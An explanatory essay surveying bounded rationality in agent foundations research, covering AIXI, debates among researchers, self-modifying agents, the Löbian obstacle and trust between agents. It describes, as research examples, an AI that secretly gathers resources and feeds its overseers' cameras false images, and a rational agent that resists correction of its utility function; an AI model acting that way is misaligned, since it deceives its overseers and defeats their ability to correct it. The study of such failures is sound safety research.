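# Bounded rationality in agent foundations: theories built around safety problems and general theories of resource-limited agents

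## What bounded rationality is and what the dispute is about

Agent foundations is the mathematical and philosophical study of what agents are, how they form beliefs and how they choose. Most people who work on it are motivated by AI safety. They want to predict, and ideally prove, what a very capable AI system will do before anyone runs it. They took their picture of a rational agent from economics and decision theory, where the agent always finds the best option without using any time or memory. Real agents have limited time and memory for finding it, and often lack some of the information they need. Bounded rationality is rational choice by an agent with these limits.

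Researchers in the field agree that agents' resources are limited, but disagree about what sort of theory is needed to account for this. Some start from one safety problem, such as whether an AI system can safely rewrite its own code, and model only the limits relevant to that problem. Others want a single account of how to design resource-limited agents for any task.

### The ideal, and what it would cost to meet it

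The ideal that both camps inherit is expected utility maximisation. An agent has several options, each option leads to various outcomes with various probabilities, and the agent gives every outcome a number, its utility, for how much it wants that outcome. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bounded Rationality* writes the value of an option P, which yields outcome $x_i$ with probability $p_i$, as

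$$V(P) = \sum_i p_i \, u(x_i)$$

and the agent takes the option with the highest V. Suppose a bet loses €10 or wins €20 at even odds. If utility is simply money, the bet is worth ½ × (−10) + ½ × 20 = 5. Raise the chance of losing to two-thirds and the value falls to 0, so the agent prefers the even odds.

In 1944, John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern gave the classic argument for why an agent's preferences should fit this formula. They assumed that the agent can rank any two options and that its rankings never run in a circle. They also assumed that when Q ranks between P and R, some lottery between P and R is exactly as good as Q, and that mixing the same third option into both P and Q, in the same proportion, never reverses their order. An agent that meets these conditions ranks options exactly as an expected utility maximiser would, for some utility function. The difficulty arises because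 the theorem covers only which preferences are consistent with one another, and not how the agent works out what to choose.

Suppose a driver must visit every city on a list once and return home by the shortest route. With n cities and a fixed starting point, the other cities can be visited in (n − 1)! orders. Reversing a trip doesn't change its length, so there are (n − 1)!/2 different round trips to compare. Ten cities give 181,440 round trips, which a computer can check in a moment. Twenty-five cities give about 3.1 × 10²³, which would take roughly ten million years to check at a billion per second.

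A better method stores the best short routes and builds longer ones from them, which takes on the order of n²2ⁿ steps. For 25 cities that is about 2 × 10¹⁰ steps, which a laptop can easily handle. For 60 cities it is about 4 × 10²¹, which would take a machine doing a billion steps a second more than a hundred thousand years. Practical solvers do much better than this on typical maps, but nobody knows a method that is guaranteed to find the shortest route and whose worst-case running time stays manageable as the number of cities grows.

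The example is awkward for the standard theory because the driver already has all the facts about the world needed to find the shortest route. The distances between 25 cities fit in a table of 300 numbers, and the shortest route follows from that table by arithmetic the driver hasn't done. Yet the rules of probability require that whatever follows from a claim be at least as probable as the claim, so a driver who is certain of the table must already be certain which route is shortest. The theory therefore assumes logical omniscience, which means that the agent knows every logical and mathematical consequence of what it knows. No physical agent satisfies this assumption, because each step of reasoning takes time and memory, and there are infinitely many consequences.

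Leonard Savage, one of the founders of the theory of subjective probability, described the difficulty in a 1967 passage that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reproduces. A person who had to bet money on a remote digit of π would need to compute the digit to comply fully with the theory, even if the computing cost more than the prize. Savage asked whether the theory could be amended to allow for the cost of thinking, or whether the attempt would end in paradox. He was inclined to think it would end in paradox, but admitted he couldn't prove it.

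Several people have since proposed repairs. I. J. Good suggested replacing the bettor's uncertainty about the digit with uncertainty about what an accomplice, who knows the digit, is holding back. Mark Schervish, Teddy Seidenfeld and Joseph Kadane kept omniscience as the standard and measured how far a reasoner falls short of it. With these proposals, we can coherently describe someone who is unsure of a mathematical fact, but they include no rule for when the bettor should stop computing. Adding "think for another minute" to the list of options doesn't easily solve this, because working out the expected utility of another minute's thought is itself a computation, and often a hard one.

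### Describing mistakes and recommending methods

In 1955 Herbert Simon, an economist and psychologist, proposed replacing the economic man, who sees every option and every consequence, with an account of rational behaviour that fits the information and computing capacity organisms actually have in the environments where they live. The phrase "bounded rationality" appeared two years later. In Simon's simplest models, the agent sets an aspiration level and searches until it finds an option that meets it. For example, a driver might decide that any route under 900 kilometres is good enough and take the first one found.

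People have since used Simon's phrase for two different projects. One is to describe human error. Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky proposed that people give a loss more weight than a gain of the same size, and whether such a theory is right depends on whether people actually behave that way. Eldad Yechiam and colleagues have reported experiments, some with small stakes, in which the effect does not appear. The other project is to say what a limited agent ought to do. Suppose the driver always heads for the nearest city not yet visited. A psychologist would ask whether drivers actually do this, while someone working on the second project would ask whether another rule, no slower to follow, would give shorter trips.

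The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy draws a finer distinction, between the standard for judging a decision, which it calls normative, and advice fitted to a particular agent's abilities, which it calls prescriptive. It gives the example of arithmetic, where Peano's axioms are the standard of correctness for both children and adults, but nobody would teach a child by reciting them. In the driver's case, the length of the route is the standard and the rule for picking the next city is the advice. Much of the difficulty in theorising about limited agents comes from the advice. Everyone agrees that a shorter route is better, but it is hard to say which procedure is best for a driver with ten minutes and a pencil.

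Agent foundations is mostly about what a limited agent ought to do. On LessWrong, the online forum where much of the field's work appears, the tag page *Bounded Rationality* calls bounded rationality "a type of rationality, not a type of irrationality". Models of apparently irrational behaviour can still count as models of bounded rationality if they explain why the behaviour is in some sense the best the agent can manage.

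In a sequence of posts called *Meta-theory of rationality*, Cole Wyeth, who describes himself as a doctoral student in computer science at Waterloo, asks when a theory of rationality is useful for building agents, for describing them, or for becoming a better one, and how closely the answers should be connected. The connection matters for safety because researchers who predict that a highly capable AI will behave like an ideal agent are using a normative theory as a forecast. That forecast depends on the assumption that capable systems end up close to the ideal.

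### AIXI

The ideal that agent foundations researchers often have in mind when they talk about limited agents is AIXI, which the computer scientist Marcus Hutter, one of Wyeth's advisers, introduced in 2000. AIXI acts in a world it knows nothing about beforehand. At each step it takes an action a and receives an observation o and a reward r. It treats every computer program q that could have produced its observations and rewards so far as a hypothesis about the world, and it gives a program of length ℓ(q) bits the weight $2^{-\ell(q)}$, so that each extra bit halves a hypothesis's weight. Then it looks ahead to some final step m and picks the action with the highest expected total reward, on the assumption that it will also choose best at every later step:

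$$a_k = \arg\max_{a_k}\sum_{o_k r_k}\cdots\max_{a_m}\sum_{o_m r_m}(r_k+\cdots+r_m)\sum_{q\,:\,U(q,\,a_1\ldots a_m)\,=\,o_1r_1\ldots o_mr_m}2^{-\ell(q)}$$

Here U is a universal computer, one that can run any program. The formula maximises expected utility, with reward as the utility, taking the expectation over every computable world. No machine can compute it, however large or fast, because the innermost sum ranges over infinitely many programs and no general procedure can tell which of them will ever produce an output. AIXI is therefore a definition of perfect performance. A limited agent can approximate it, and researchers can ask how much the agent loses by approximating.

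### The dispute

On 17 February 2026 Wyeth posted *We are confused about agency* on LessWrong. The short essay objects to the phrase in its title, which he hears constantly in agent foundations, usually as an argument for delaying AI until certain mathematics is finished. He thinks there is about a 65% chance that the phrase simply misdescribes the state of knowledge, and he would rather researchers named the particular confusions that bear on safety, such as those about corrigibility, the property of an agent that lets its operators correct it or shut it down. Richard Ngo, a researcher formerly at OpenAI, replied that progress comes instead from treating the anomalies of expected utility maximisation as clues to a better theory of agency as a whole, much as a physicist before Einstein might have treated puzzles about space and time. Wyeth answered that expected utility works quite well for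 ideal agents and that he doesn't expect a very clean theory for bounded ones. Ngo conceded that his objection had assumed such a theory exists, and said he hadn't previously thought of that as the crux of their disagreement. Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, who had by then left alignment research, argued that a mind that can rewrite itself may drop whatever safety property its designers gave it. He thinks it is very hard to know which properties will last without understanding minds in general.

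Two independent questions are easy to confuse here. The first is whether a theory starts from a safety problem or from agents in general. The second is whether it includes resource limits from the outset or adds them only after somebody has solved the problem for an agent with unlimited computing power. There is work in all four combinations.

AIXI is a theory of agents in general that ignores limits on computation. Bounded optimality, which Stuart Russell and Devika Subramanian developed in the 1990s, is also about agents in general, but it includes those limits. An agent is boundedly optimal if its program does at least as well as any other program on the same machine in the same environments. Other work starts from safety problems. *Corrigibility*, which Nate Soares and colleagues published in 2015, is about how to give an agent a shutdown button that it has no incentive to disable or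 to press itself. The agent in their model computes expected utilities exactly, and the model ignores the resources this would take. In 2018, Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei addressed the problem of how a person can supervise an AI system whose work is too hard to check directly. They proposed debate, in which two systems argue against each other in front of a human judge, to deal with the judge's limits.

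| | Unlimited computation assumed first | Limits included from the start |
|---|---|---|
| **Starts from a safety problem** | The shutdown problem (Soares and colleagues) | Debate before a limited judge (Irving, Christiano and Amodei) |
| **Starts from agents in general** | AIXI (Hutter) | Bounded optimality (Russell and Subramanian) |

Whether to start from safety problems or from a general theory is a separate question from whether to include resource limits from the beginning. The objection that no real machine could do what a theory describes applies equally to AIXI and to the agent in *Corrigibility*, so it is not an argument for starting from safety problems. Someone convinced that limits must be included from the beginning still has to choose between something like debate and something like bounded optimality. Wyeth and Ngo disagree mainly about where to start, and most sharply when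 the agents are limited, because Wyeth has no great objection to the general theory of ideal agents.

"Problem-driven" and "general" describe tendencies in where researchers start, and some researchers do both kinds of work. Wyeth recommends narrow problems, but his own research, on algorithmic probability and sequential decisions, descends from AIXI and is very general. He also makes an exception for Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel, who he thinks are attacking the confusion about agency more or less directly, and he would like them to continue. Ngo wants a very general theory to help with a safety problem. In *Richard Ngo's Shortform*, he holds that the principles of agency are "scale-free", so that evidence from economics, sociology and politics bears on AI alignment.

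## The case for starting from specific safety problems

Wyeth argues for working on narrow problems. The purpose of the research is safe AI, so he thinks researchers should work on whatever stands in the way of that. In his view, existing fields already supply most of the concepts people need to talk about agents, leaving only a short list of specific confusions that bear on safety. He adds that even a good general theory of agents wouldn't be enough to make AI safe. In the comments on *We are confused about agency*, other researchers challenged almost every step of this argument.

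### The moon landing comparison

Wyeth calls AI safety "fundamentally an engineering problem, not a scientific problem". He compares it to the moon landing, where people had a fixed goal and worked on the obstacles to it instead of looking for a new paradigm. He thinks Ngo, who had compared the field to physics before Einstein, needs to explain why making AI safe is more like inventing relativity than like reaching the moon. He also doubts that Einstein's example supports Ngo, because special relativity seems to have grown out of a specific problem with the existing theory, namely that the speed of light is the same for every observer moving at constant velocity.

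Another commenter replied that in an engineering problem, people already understand the principles and only have to trade cost against safety. This commenter thought AI safety was about as far along as moon travel was at the time of the Tsiolkovsky rocket equation. The equation, published in 1903, 66 years before the moon landing, gives the speed a rocket gains by burning a given share of its mass. Wyeth answered that an engineering problem can contain scientific subproblems, and that safety is engineering because it aims to bring about an effect, whatever understanding that takes. The commenter agreed with him on the facts but found it misleading to call the science a subproblem when it was by far the larger part of the work.

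If agent foundations is engineering, researchers should judge a theory by whether it helps make AI safe, but a very general theory might pass that test. For example, the rocket equation applies to every rocket, and the engineers who planned the moon landing relied on it. To justify narrow research, Wyeth therefore also needs the claim that the general concepts are mostly in place.

### What existing fields already supply

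Statistics, economics, game theory, learning theory and several other fields study agents, and they share powerful tools such as probability theory. Wyeth thinks this knowledge is very likely enough to spell out most of the necessary concepts, though he admits that one person can hardly learn it all and that he hasn't done so yet. He compares agency to life. Biologists have some general principles, such as evolution and thermodynamic limits, and beyond those they study a great variety of mechanisms.

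*Embedded Agency* (2019), by Abram Demski and Scott Garrabrant, is the standard statement of what researchers still don't understand. It describes a man playing a video game, who sees only the screen, acts only through the controller and can hold the whole game in his head. A real agent is part of the world it reasons about, and the paper sets out four kinds of unsolved problem about how such an agent could pursue its goals. AIXI resembles the man playing the game. In *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Wyeth and Hutter (2025) tried to state exactly the failures that people commonly attribute to AIXI as a model of embedded agents, and to prove that they occur. They worked mainly with a variant of AIXI that predicts its own actions and its observations together. They did this within the existing theory, which suggests that researchers have the concepts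 to describe these difficulties. It is weaker evidence that the same concepts will solve them, since the proofs are about how a leading model fails.

Benson-Tilsen said he had searched several fields for relevant ideas and found little. He also thought that a large literature with shared concepts proves little, because biologists had one before Darwin. Wyeth replied that biologists then lacked even a partial answer to central questions such as where species come from. He suspected that the theory of agency today is more formal, complete and unified than biology was in 1800, but said he didn't know the history well enough to be sure. He allowed that Lamarck had a partly right theory of adaptation, and thought that the period between Lamarck and Darwin was short. But Lamarck published his main book in 1809 and *On the Origin of Species* appeared fifty years later, so a biologist could have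 spent a whole career in between with a unifying theory that was badly wrong.

Benson-Tilsen extended the point to later biologists. Someone working in 1900, he argued, knew about evolution but not about gene regulatory networks, through which genes switch one another on and off, and had no way of noticing the gap. He asked Wyeth what a well-read person could now achieve. Wyeth said a unified picture that explains agency about as well as evolution and genetics explain life, or perhaps a little worse. Benson-Tilsen called this a low bar, and the two agreed that meeting it would not be enough for alignment. Their remaining disagreement is mostly about which concepts to develop next.

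Some researchers see an earlier gap, in the definition of an agent. *Agent foundations*, Wyeth's essay defending the general approach, describes agents as a real phenomenon that people study with mathematics, though they are still working out which mathematical objects to use. When a commenter asked him which of about twenty candidates were agents, Wyeth included a nematode worm and the company Amazon, ruled out evolution by natural selection, and said that treating the United Kingdom as an agent is sometimes useful. He regards agents as a loose cluster of things that learn and plan, and doesn't think safety research needs a sharp boundary around that cluster. He would rather discuss the dangerous properties of particular algorithms.

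In *The AIXI perspective on AI Safety*, posted in March 2026, Wyeth warns that his career may bias him in favour of AIXI.

### The particular confusions

The first confusion on Wyeth's list is about reading what a system knows. Someone could print out a chess program's millions of numerical parameters and still not know why it gave up a knight. Wyeth writes that a powerful learner like that is easier to design than one whose knowledge people can read, and he thinks researchers don't yet know exactly what "readable" would mean here or whether it is possible. He also lists corrigibility and other ways of keeping a system unambitious.

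He suspects that both belong under what Demski calls understanding trust. People who could read a system's knowledge would have grounds for trusting it, and a corrigible system in a sense trusts the people who correct it. He is confused about how the two are connected.

Demski's work on trust is broader than its place on this list suggests, because it applies a general theory, logical induction, to a safety question. *Abram Demski*, a mentor profile from the research training programme MATS, describes a model with two logical inductors, which are reasoners that assign probabilities to mathematical statements and improve as they compute for longer. One represents human scientific and philosophical progress, the other represents progress by AI, and the question is when one should trust the other. In his *Understanding Trust project update*, from early 2026, Demski also hopes that a better theory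 of concepts will soon let researchers define agency, alignment and corrigibility in a single formalism.

Wyeth's evidence that limited theories are useful is the Markov decision process, a reinforcement learning model in which what happens next depends only on the current state and the agent's action. In *What makes a theory of intelligence useful*, he calls it much less elegant and much more limited than AIXI, but probably far more useful so far. Its assumption holds exactly for many video games, and people have used it to invent many practical algorithms. He doesn't expect such assumptions to lead to general intelligence, so the example shows only that a restricted model works well where its restrictions hold. He urges researchers to keep asking how their theories could become useful, particularly if they think powerful AI is close. In mid-2025 he put the chance of artificial general intelligence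 within a few years below 50%, but high enough for him to concentrate on getting safety research out quickly.

He suggested replacing "we are confused about agency" with "we are confused about AI alignment", which he considered narrower and more useful. Benson-Tilsen thought the new wording would mislead people into believing that researchers understand agents and their goals, and have trouble only with changing those goals. Wyeth considers it a strategic mistake to try to work out what a mind is when the goal is to understand what trust is.

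### Why a general theory would not be enough

Even if someone found a compact general theory and built an agent from it, Wyeth thinks the agent would become opaque as it ran. Its designers would understand the program they wrote, but not what it had learned. He argues this at more length in *Glass box learners want to be black box*, where he guesses that a fairly short algorithm for intelligence is possible, and that it will look like noise after it has learned and rewritten itself for long enough.

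One of his reasons is a theorem by Shane Legg about prediction. Take a program p that reads a string of 0s and 1s and predicts the next one, and build a sequence that always does the opposite:

$$x_{t+1} = 1 - p(x_1 \ldots x_t)$$

The program p gets every digit of this sequence wrong, but the sequence is at most slightly more complex than p, because it can be generated by running p and flipping its answers. If x is the sequence and K is the length of the shortest program that produces an object, then K(x) ≤ K(p) + c, where c is a small constant for the flipping. A predictor that can learn every sequence of complexity up to n must therefore have a complexity of at least about n. The short programs that train language models don't contradict this, because a trained model has also absorbed an enormous amount of text and is very complex.

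Wyeth draws another reason from data compression. Anyone who can still see a pattern in a file can compress it further, so a fully compressed file looks random. If understanding something means compressing it, deep knowledge would also look random to an outside observer.

A commenter on the essay reached a similar view by considering the world's complexity. Designers could write facts such as the usual colour of tyres into the source code, but the code would be enormous and unreadable. Otherwise they must write an algorithm that learns such facts. That algorithm might be short and clear, but GPT-3's was too, and the trained model is still hard to understand.

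Another commenter objected that people who deeply understand a design can at least rule out particular failures. One such failure is Pascal's mugging, in which a stranger gets an expected utility maximiser to hand over its money by promising an astronomically large reward that the agent considers very unlikely but not impossible. An agent with tightly bounded probabilities can't fall for this. The commenter granted that a safe system has to avoid every failure, and that understanding a system often just means knowing how it will kill you. Wyeth expects a deeper understanding of intelligence would probably lead to safer algorithms, because designers could choose more wisely what to optimise. He also hopes decision theory will help people divide a black box into smaller ones, with prediction in one and planning in another, until they know how each part works.

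The opacity argument shows at most that a general theory is insufficient for safety, which is compatible with Benson-Tilsen's view that one is necessary. The argument also applies to narrow theories, because a learner designed around a precise definition of corrigibility would also accumulate knowledge that people can't read. Wyeth answers that opacity is a problem of communication between people and a particular system, which is already on his list.

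### Designing one system and verifying any system

Benson-Tilsen wrote that designing a mind to have specifiable effects is "out of order" until people understand what determines the effects of minds in general. Wyeth disagreed, arguing that it is often easier to design one thing that works predictably than to check whether an arbitrary thing works. He compared this to software, where people can write programs that they can verify even though they can't verify every program.

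A program that counts down by 1 from a positive whole number and stops at 0 will obviously finish. Another program halves its number when it is even, triples it and adds 1 when it is odd, and stops at 1. Mathematicians have tried for decades to prove that this second program finishes from every positive whole number. A programmer who needs a countdown can write the first program and ignore the second.

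Benson-Tilsen agreed that his sentence was wrong if read that way. He said he had been describing a tension: designers need only one mind that works, but they can't design it without understanding minds somewhat more generally. He didn't know how much more general that understanding had to be.

The comparison with software has two main weaknesses. First, nobody has specified corrigibility as exactly as a programmer can specify what a countdown should do. Wyeth can reply that this is why people should work on a specification. The second weakness is harder for him to answer. The countdown program never changes, but he expects a capable learner to rewrite itself until it looks like noise, so a proof about the learner's original program would have to cover every program it might become.

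### How far Wyeth commits himself

Wyeth labels *We are confused about agency* as speculation. His 65% applies only to the choice of the word "confused", and he gives no number for his research advice. He grants that following curiosity is useful as a local research strategy, but thinks people often use this as an excuse. He makes an exception for Kosoy and Appel because he considers them very good at general work, and he says some people should do it. He says nearly all the other established research programmes he knows of already identify a confusion relevant to safety. If so, his advice would change how people in agent foundations talk about their work more than what they work on.

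### Starting from one kind of failure

Paul Christiano reached a similar position in a different way. *My research methodology* (Christiano, 2021) starts from a single failure, an AI that strategically deceives people and resists correction. He proposes a training method, looks for a plausible story in which it produces such an AI, and then changes the method to rule out that story. He wants a method that works whatever neural networks turn out to learn, so one plausible story is enough to reject a proposal.

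In one of Christiano's examples, an AI predicts what a set of cameras would show after each possible plan. People rate the predicted videos, and the AI carries out the plan it expects them to rate highest. In the failure story, the AI understands the world better than the raters do, and it finds a plan that secretly gathers resources and uses them to feed the cameras convincing false images. Christiano doesn't need a general theory of agents to describe this failure, because the only limit that matters is that people can't see everything the AI can.

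He considers computing limits when he checks whether a story is consistent. He once imagined an AI that predicts everything, including people, by simulating atoms, then noticed that no computer can run a detailed simulation of a world that contains it. He revised the story so that the AI uses coarser concepts that are still unfamiliar to people, and the original difficulty returned.

Eliezer Yudkowsky objected to Christiano's description of this failure as extreme and somewhat strange. He considers it the default result of optimising for almost anything, and said that nobody could yet sketch code that avoids it. Christiano replied by comparing the problem to computer security. Careless code might let a compressed file record everything the user types once it is opened, but competent programmers should be able to prevent that whatever the facts about compression. Both men accept that the failure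 happens without precautions. Christiano is confident that people can rule it out without first learning what kinds of minds training produces, but he admits that this confidence rests largely on intuition.

He also admits that "plausible story" is a vague standard, but points out that early cryptographers had the same problem. They began with stories about how someone might learn part of a secret, and only gradually arrived at exact definitions of security. He estimated a 25–50% chance of finding a strategy with no plausible failure story. He thought it about equally likely that theory would yield no big insights, so he wanted experimental work to continue alongside it.

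## Problem-driven models of self-modification, trust in successors and cooperation between programs

A proof that an AI system's program is safe stops being useful if the system replaces that program. Researchers have built several mathematical models of this problem. Some describe an agent that can rewrite itself, and others describe an agent deciding whether to trust a successor. In a closely related model, two programs read each other's code and then decide whether to cooperate. Each model omits most of the limits that real agents face, and its results depend heavily on which limits it includes.

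### Self-modification by a perfectly rational agent

In 2008 Stephen Omohundro argued that any sufficiently intelligent agent will try to preserve its goals, because it is more likely to achieve a goal if its future versions share it. Everitt, Filan and colleagues formalized this argument in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (2016) and found that it holds for only one of three kinds of agent.

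In the model, a policy is a rule that picks the agent's next action from everything it has done and observed so far. At each step the agent chooses both an action in the world and the policy it will follow from the next step onwards. It leaves itself unchanged by choosing its current policy again. Its utility function gives each step a value between 0 and 1, and each step counts γ times as much as the one before, where the discount factor γ is less than 1. The agent's total utility is therefore at most 1 + γ + γ² + … = 1/(1 − γ), which is 10 if γ is 0.9.

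The three kinds of agent differ in how they calculate Q, the value of taking an action. Let h′ be the history after the action and the observation that follows it. The agent's present policy and utility function are π and u, and the ones it will have after the action are π′ and u′. V is the value of everything that comes later, on the assumption that the agent follows the policy in the superscript:

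$$\begin{aligned}
Q_{\text{hedonistic}} &= \mathbb{E}\,[\,u'(h') + \gamma V^{\pi}(h')\,]\\
Q_{\text{ignorant}} &= \mathbb{E}\,[\,u(h') + \gamma V^{\pi}(h')\,]\\
Q_{\text{realistic}} &= \mathbb{E}\,[\,u(h') + \gamma V^{\pi'}(h')\,]
\end{aligned}$$

Suppose an agent plays chess by typing its moves into a text interface, and a bug in the interface lets it type a command that resets its utility function to 1 in every situation. A hedonistic agent scores each future with the utility function it will have by then, so it assigns the command the maximum value, 1/(1 − γ), whatever happens on the board. In the worst case, it then cares only about surviving so that it can keep receiving maximum utility.

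An ignorant agent scores the future with its present utility function but assumes that it will keep following its present policy whatever it changes about itself. All self-modifications look equally good to it, so it may damage itself by accident. A realistic agent also uses its present utility function, but it correctly predicts that it will follow the new policy after a modification. It can foresee that a version of itself with a constant score would play worse chess, so it doesn't type the command.

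Everitt and colleagues prove that if a realistic agent starts with an optimal policy, every policy it later adopts will choose actions that are just as good by the original utility function. At each step, an agent that is choosing optimally won't install a policy that would act badly after some possible observation. The model gives every observation a probability above zero, so installing that policy would lower the expected value. The theorem covers all optimal policies, including those that break ties at random, whereas Bill Hibbard had previously shown only that at least one optimal policy avoids self-modification.

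The theorem doesn't rule out the agent tampering with the chess program so that it reports false wins, since that changes the agent's observations but not its utility function. It also assumes that the agent knows what each modification would do. The model puts no limit on computation, and the agent finds the exact optimum over all possible futures.

This way of making self-modification harmless also makes corrigibility harder. If the designers want to correct a mistake in the utility function, a realistic agent will resist for the same reason that it refuses to type the command. It may also switch off its exploration, or its process for learning what people value, if these lower its expected utility as it currently measures it.

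### Small mistakes that grow

Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak (2020), in *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify*, kept this model but dropped the assumption that the agent is perfect. They studied four imperfections. An agent may choose actions that are slightly worse than the best, or it may choose perfectly but with a slightly wrong utility function, slightly wrong predictions, or a discount factor that is too low. For each, they worked out the most utility the agent could lose from step t onwards. In the table, ε is the size of the error, and the last column gives the results for γ = 0.9 and ε = 0.01.

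| Imperfection | Upper bound on the loss | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Choices up to ε worse than the best | min(ε/γᵗ⁻¹, 1/(1 − γ)) | 0.01 at step 1, rising to 10 at step 67 |
| Utility function wrong by up to ε | 2ε/(1 − γ) | 0.2 at every step |
| Predictions wrong by up to ε | 2/(1 − γ) − 2/(1 − γ(1 − ε)) | About 1.65 at every step |
| Discount factor too low | Depends on both factors | About 87 out of 100 if the right factor is 0.99 |

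Only imperfect choice gives a loss that grows with time, and it grows exponentially. The derivation is short. Let δ be the utility the agent can expect to lose from step t onwards because it has replaced its original policy. From the point of view of step 1, that loss counts for only γᵗ⁻¹δ, because of the discounting. At step 1 the agent accepted a plan at most ε worse than the best, so

$$\gamma^{t-1}\delta \le \epsilon, \qquad\text{and therefore}\qquad \delta \le \frac{\epsilon}{\gamma^{t-1}}.$$

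The loss also can't exceed 1/(1 − γ), because that is the most utility there is to lose. If ε is 0, so is δ, which recovers the reassuring result for perfect agents.

With γ = 0.9 and ε = 0.01, the bound grows about tenfold every 22 steps, from 0.01 at step 1 to about 0.1 at step 23 and about 1 at step 45. At step 67 it reaches the ceiling of 10, which is everything the agent could still have earned.

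An agent can actually perform this badly. Suppose it earns 1 for each step it works and 0 for each step it idles. Its first policy works and installs a second policy, which works and installs a third, and so on for 66 steps. The policy installed for step 67 idles, as do all later ones. Measured from step 1, the loss from idling forever from step 67 is 0.9⁶⁶ × 10, or about 0.0096, which is within the tolerance. If the idling began one step earlier, the loss would be about 0.0106, and the agent's first choice would exceed the tolerance.

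Self-modification matters here because the original policy is still fairly good. Restoring it at step 67 would make the agent work for another 66 steps. But the agent has replaced it with a policy that never works again, and the model doesn't apply the original tolerance to the replacement. A fixed policy that stays within 0.01 of the best from every point onwards can't end up in this position.

An agent with slightly wrong knowledge avoids the problem because it still optimises perfectly according to that knowledge. It never adopts a policy it considers worse, so its later policies are all optimal by the same slightly wrong standard. The loss therefore stays steady, but it can still be large. An agent that discounts at 0.9 when the right factor is 0.99 might collect all the available reward in the first six or seven steps and give up nearly all of it after that.

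It is unclear how worrying the exponential result should be. Someone who values the future at the agent's discount rate loses at most 0.01, because the damage comes so late. The loss matters to people who care about the distant future and added the discount for convenience, perhaps because planning without it would take too much computation. Tětek and colleagues think this second case is more likely. An agent that discounts more heavily can collapse sooner. The bound reaches its ceiling at step 918 with γ = 0.99 and at step 9 with γ = 0.5.

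The theorem describes the worst case, so an agent within the tolerance may never deteriorate. But the bound is an average over what the agent might observe, so an agent could stay within its tolerance of 0.01 while adopting a policy that loses 9 units of utility after an observation with probability 0.001.

The tolerance ε represents every limit on the agent's reasoning. The model has no clock, memory or search procedure to explain the agent's mistakes. The agent can't reason about its own unreliability any more accurately than about anything else, and no operator can correct it. Tětek and colleagues suspect that more realistic models would show similar growth, but they haven't proved it. They suggest studying agents that can make large errors, but only rarely.

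Their derivation needs little more than discounting and a tolerance that the agent applies once at the start, so a similar argument should cover an agent that hands its later decisions to a different AI system. The argument would be of little use for designing a debate in front of a human judge, because the designers need to know which mistakes the judge will make, and a single number doesn't identify those mistakes.

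### The Löbian obstacle

A cautious designer might let an agent replace its program only when the agent can prove that the replacement is safe. *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI* (Yudkowsky and Herreshoff, 2013) studies such agents, and calls an agent "tiling" if it approves the construction of very similar agents, which approve similar agents in turn. The most straightforward way of building one fails because of Löb's theorem in logic, a difficulty known as the Löbian obstacle.

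Suppose an agent reasons in a formal system T, such as the standard axioms of arithmetic, and acts only when T proves that the action is safe. It is considering a successor that follows the same rule. It can't check the successor's actions one by one, because a successor is mainly useful for situations the agent hasn't worked through. Instead, it needs to argue that everything the successor does will be safe, because the successor acts only when T proves that an action is safe, and whatever T proves is true.

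The trouble is the claim that whatever T proves is true. Write □φ for "T proves φ". The agent needs T to prove □φ → φ for every statement φ about safety that might come up. In 1955 the logician Martin Löb showed that

$$\text{if } T \vdash \Box\varphi \to \varphi, \text{ then } T \vdash \varphi,$$

where ⊢ means "proves". So T can vouch for its own proofs of φ only when it already proves φ. If T could vouch for all its proofs, it could vouch for a proof that 0 = 1, and by Löb's theorem it would then prove that 0 = 1.

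Löb's argument uses a sentence ψ that amounts to "if T proves this sentence, then φ". Suppose T proves ψ. Then T proves □ψ → φ, because that is what ψ means. T also proves □ψ, because checking a proof is a mechanical task that T can describe, so T proves φ. This reasoning can take place inside T, so T proves □ψ → □φ. Now suppose also that T proves □φ → φ. Then T proves □ψ → φ, which is ψ itself. Since T proves ψ, it also proves □ψ, and therefore φ.

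An agent can still approve a successor that reasons in a weaker system. For example, an agent that uses arithmetic plus the axiom that everything arithmetic proves is true can trust a successor that uses arithmetic alone. But that successor can't approve a copy of itself by the same argument, only a successor that uses a still weaker system. Each generation can prove less than the one before, which is the opposite of what people expect from a self-improving system.

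The limit in this model is on what a formal system can prove about itself, so more time or memory wouldn't remove it. The model ignores the computation needed to find proofs. It also ignores uncertainty, since the agent either has a proof or doesn't. The obstacle therefore applies to any agent that requires proof within a single system of this kind, whatever the agent's purpose, but an agent that weighs probabilities may avoid it.

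Researchers have tried to get round the obstacle both within logic and outside it. LessWrong's *tiling agents* page lists a 2014 post on a technique called transfinite parametric polymorphism, a 2015 draft that uses paraconsistent logic, in which a contradiction doesn't make every statement provable, and a 2018 attempt based on probabilities. The titles of the last two describe them as a "very early draft" and a "preliminary attempt". In 2025 James Payor's *Working through a small tiling result* took a simple program that fails to prove itself safe and restored its self-trust by adjusting its rule.

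### Trusting a later self without a proof

Stuart Armstrong pointed out in 2013 that Löb's theorem doesn't hold for probabilistic reasoning, but he didn't show that probabilistic agents would trust their successors. Demski, Hsia and Rapoport give some first results showing such trust in *Understanding Trust* (2025). By their definition, one agent trusts another, which may be its own later self, if it wouldn't prefer to modify the other when given the chance. In *Seeking Collaborators* (2024), Demski had called self-trust the bottleneck for avoiding harmful self-modification.

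The agents in these results follow updateless decision theory, which Wei Dai proposed in 2009. An updateless agent takes the action it would have wanted to commit to before learning what situation it is in. Suppose a perfect predictor tosses a fair coin. On heads, it asks the agent for $10. On tails, it pays the agent $100, but only if the agent would have handed over the $10 on heads. Once the agent has seen heads, paying only loses it $10. Before the toss, though, a commitment to pay has an expected value of ½ × 100 − ½ × 10 = $45. An updateless agent therefore pays on heads, without having to bind itself in advance. An agent that decides by its latest information would refuse, so before the toss it doesn't trust its later self and would like to bind it to pay.

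In one version of the theory, the agent chooses its entire policy in a single calculation. Demski and colleagues assume that the world rewards only outward behaviour. For every policy that involves self-modification, another policy then behaves identically without it and earns just as much, so the agent has no reason to modify itself. They find this proof unsatisfying because it contains only one decision, so there is no later self to trust. They want results that satisfy what Yudkowsky and Herreshoff called the Vingean principle, which requires an agent to be able to trust another without predicting exactly what it will do.

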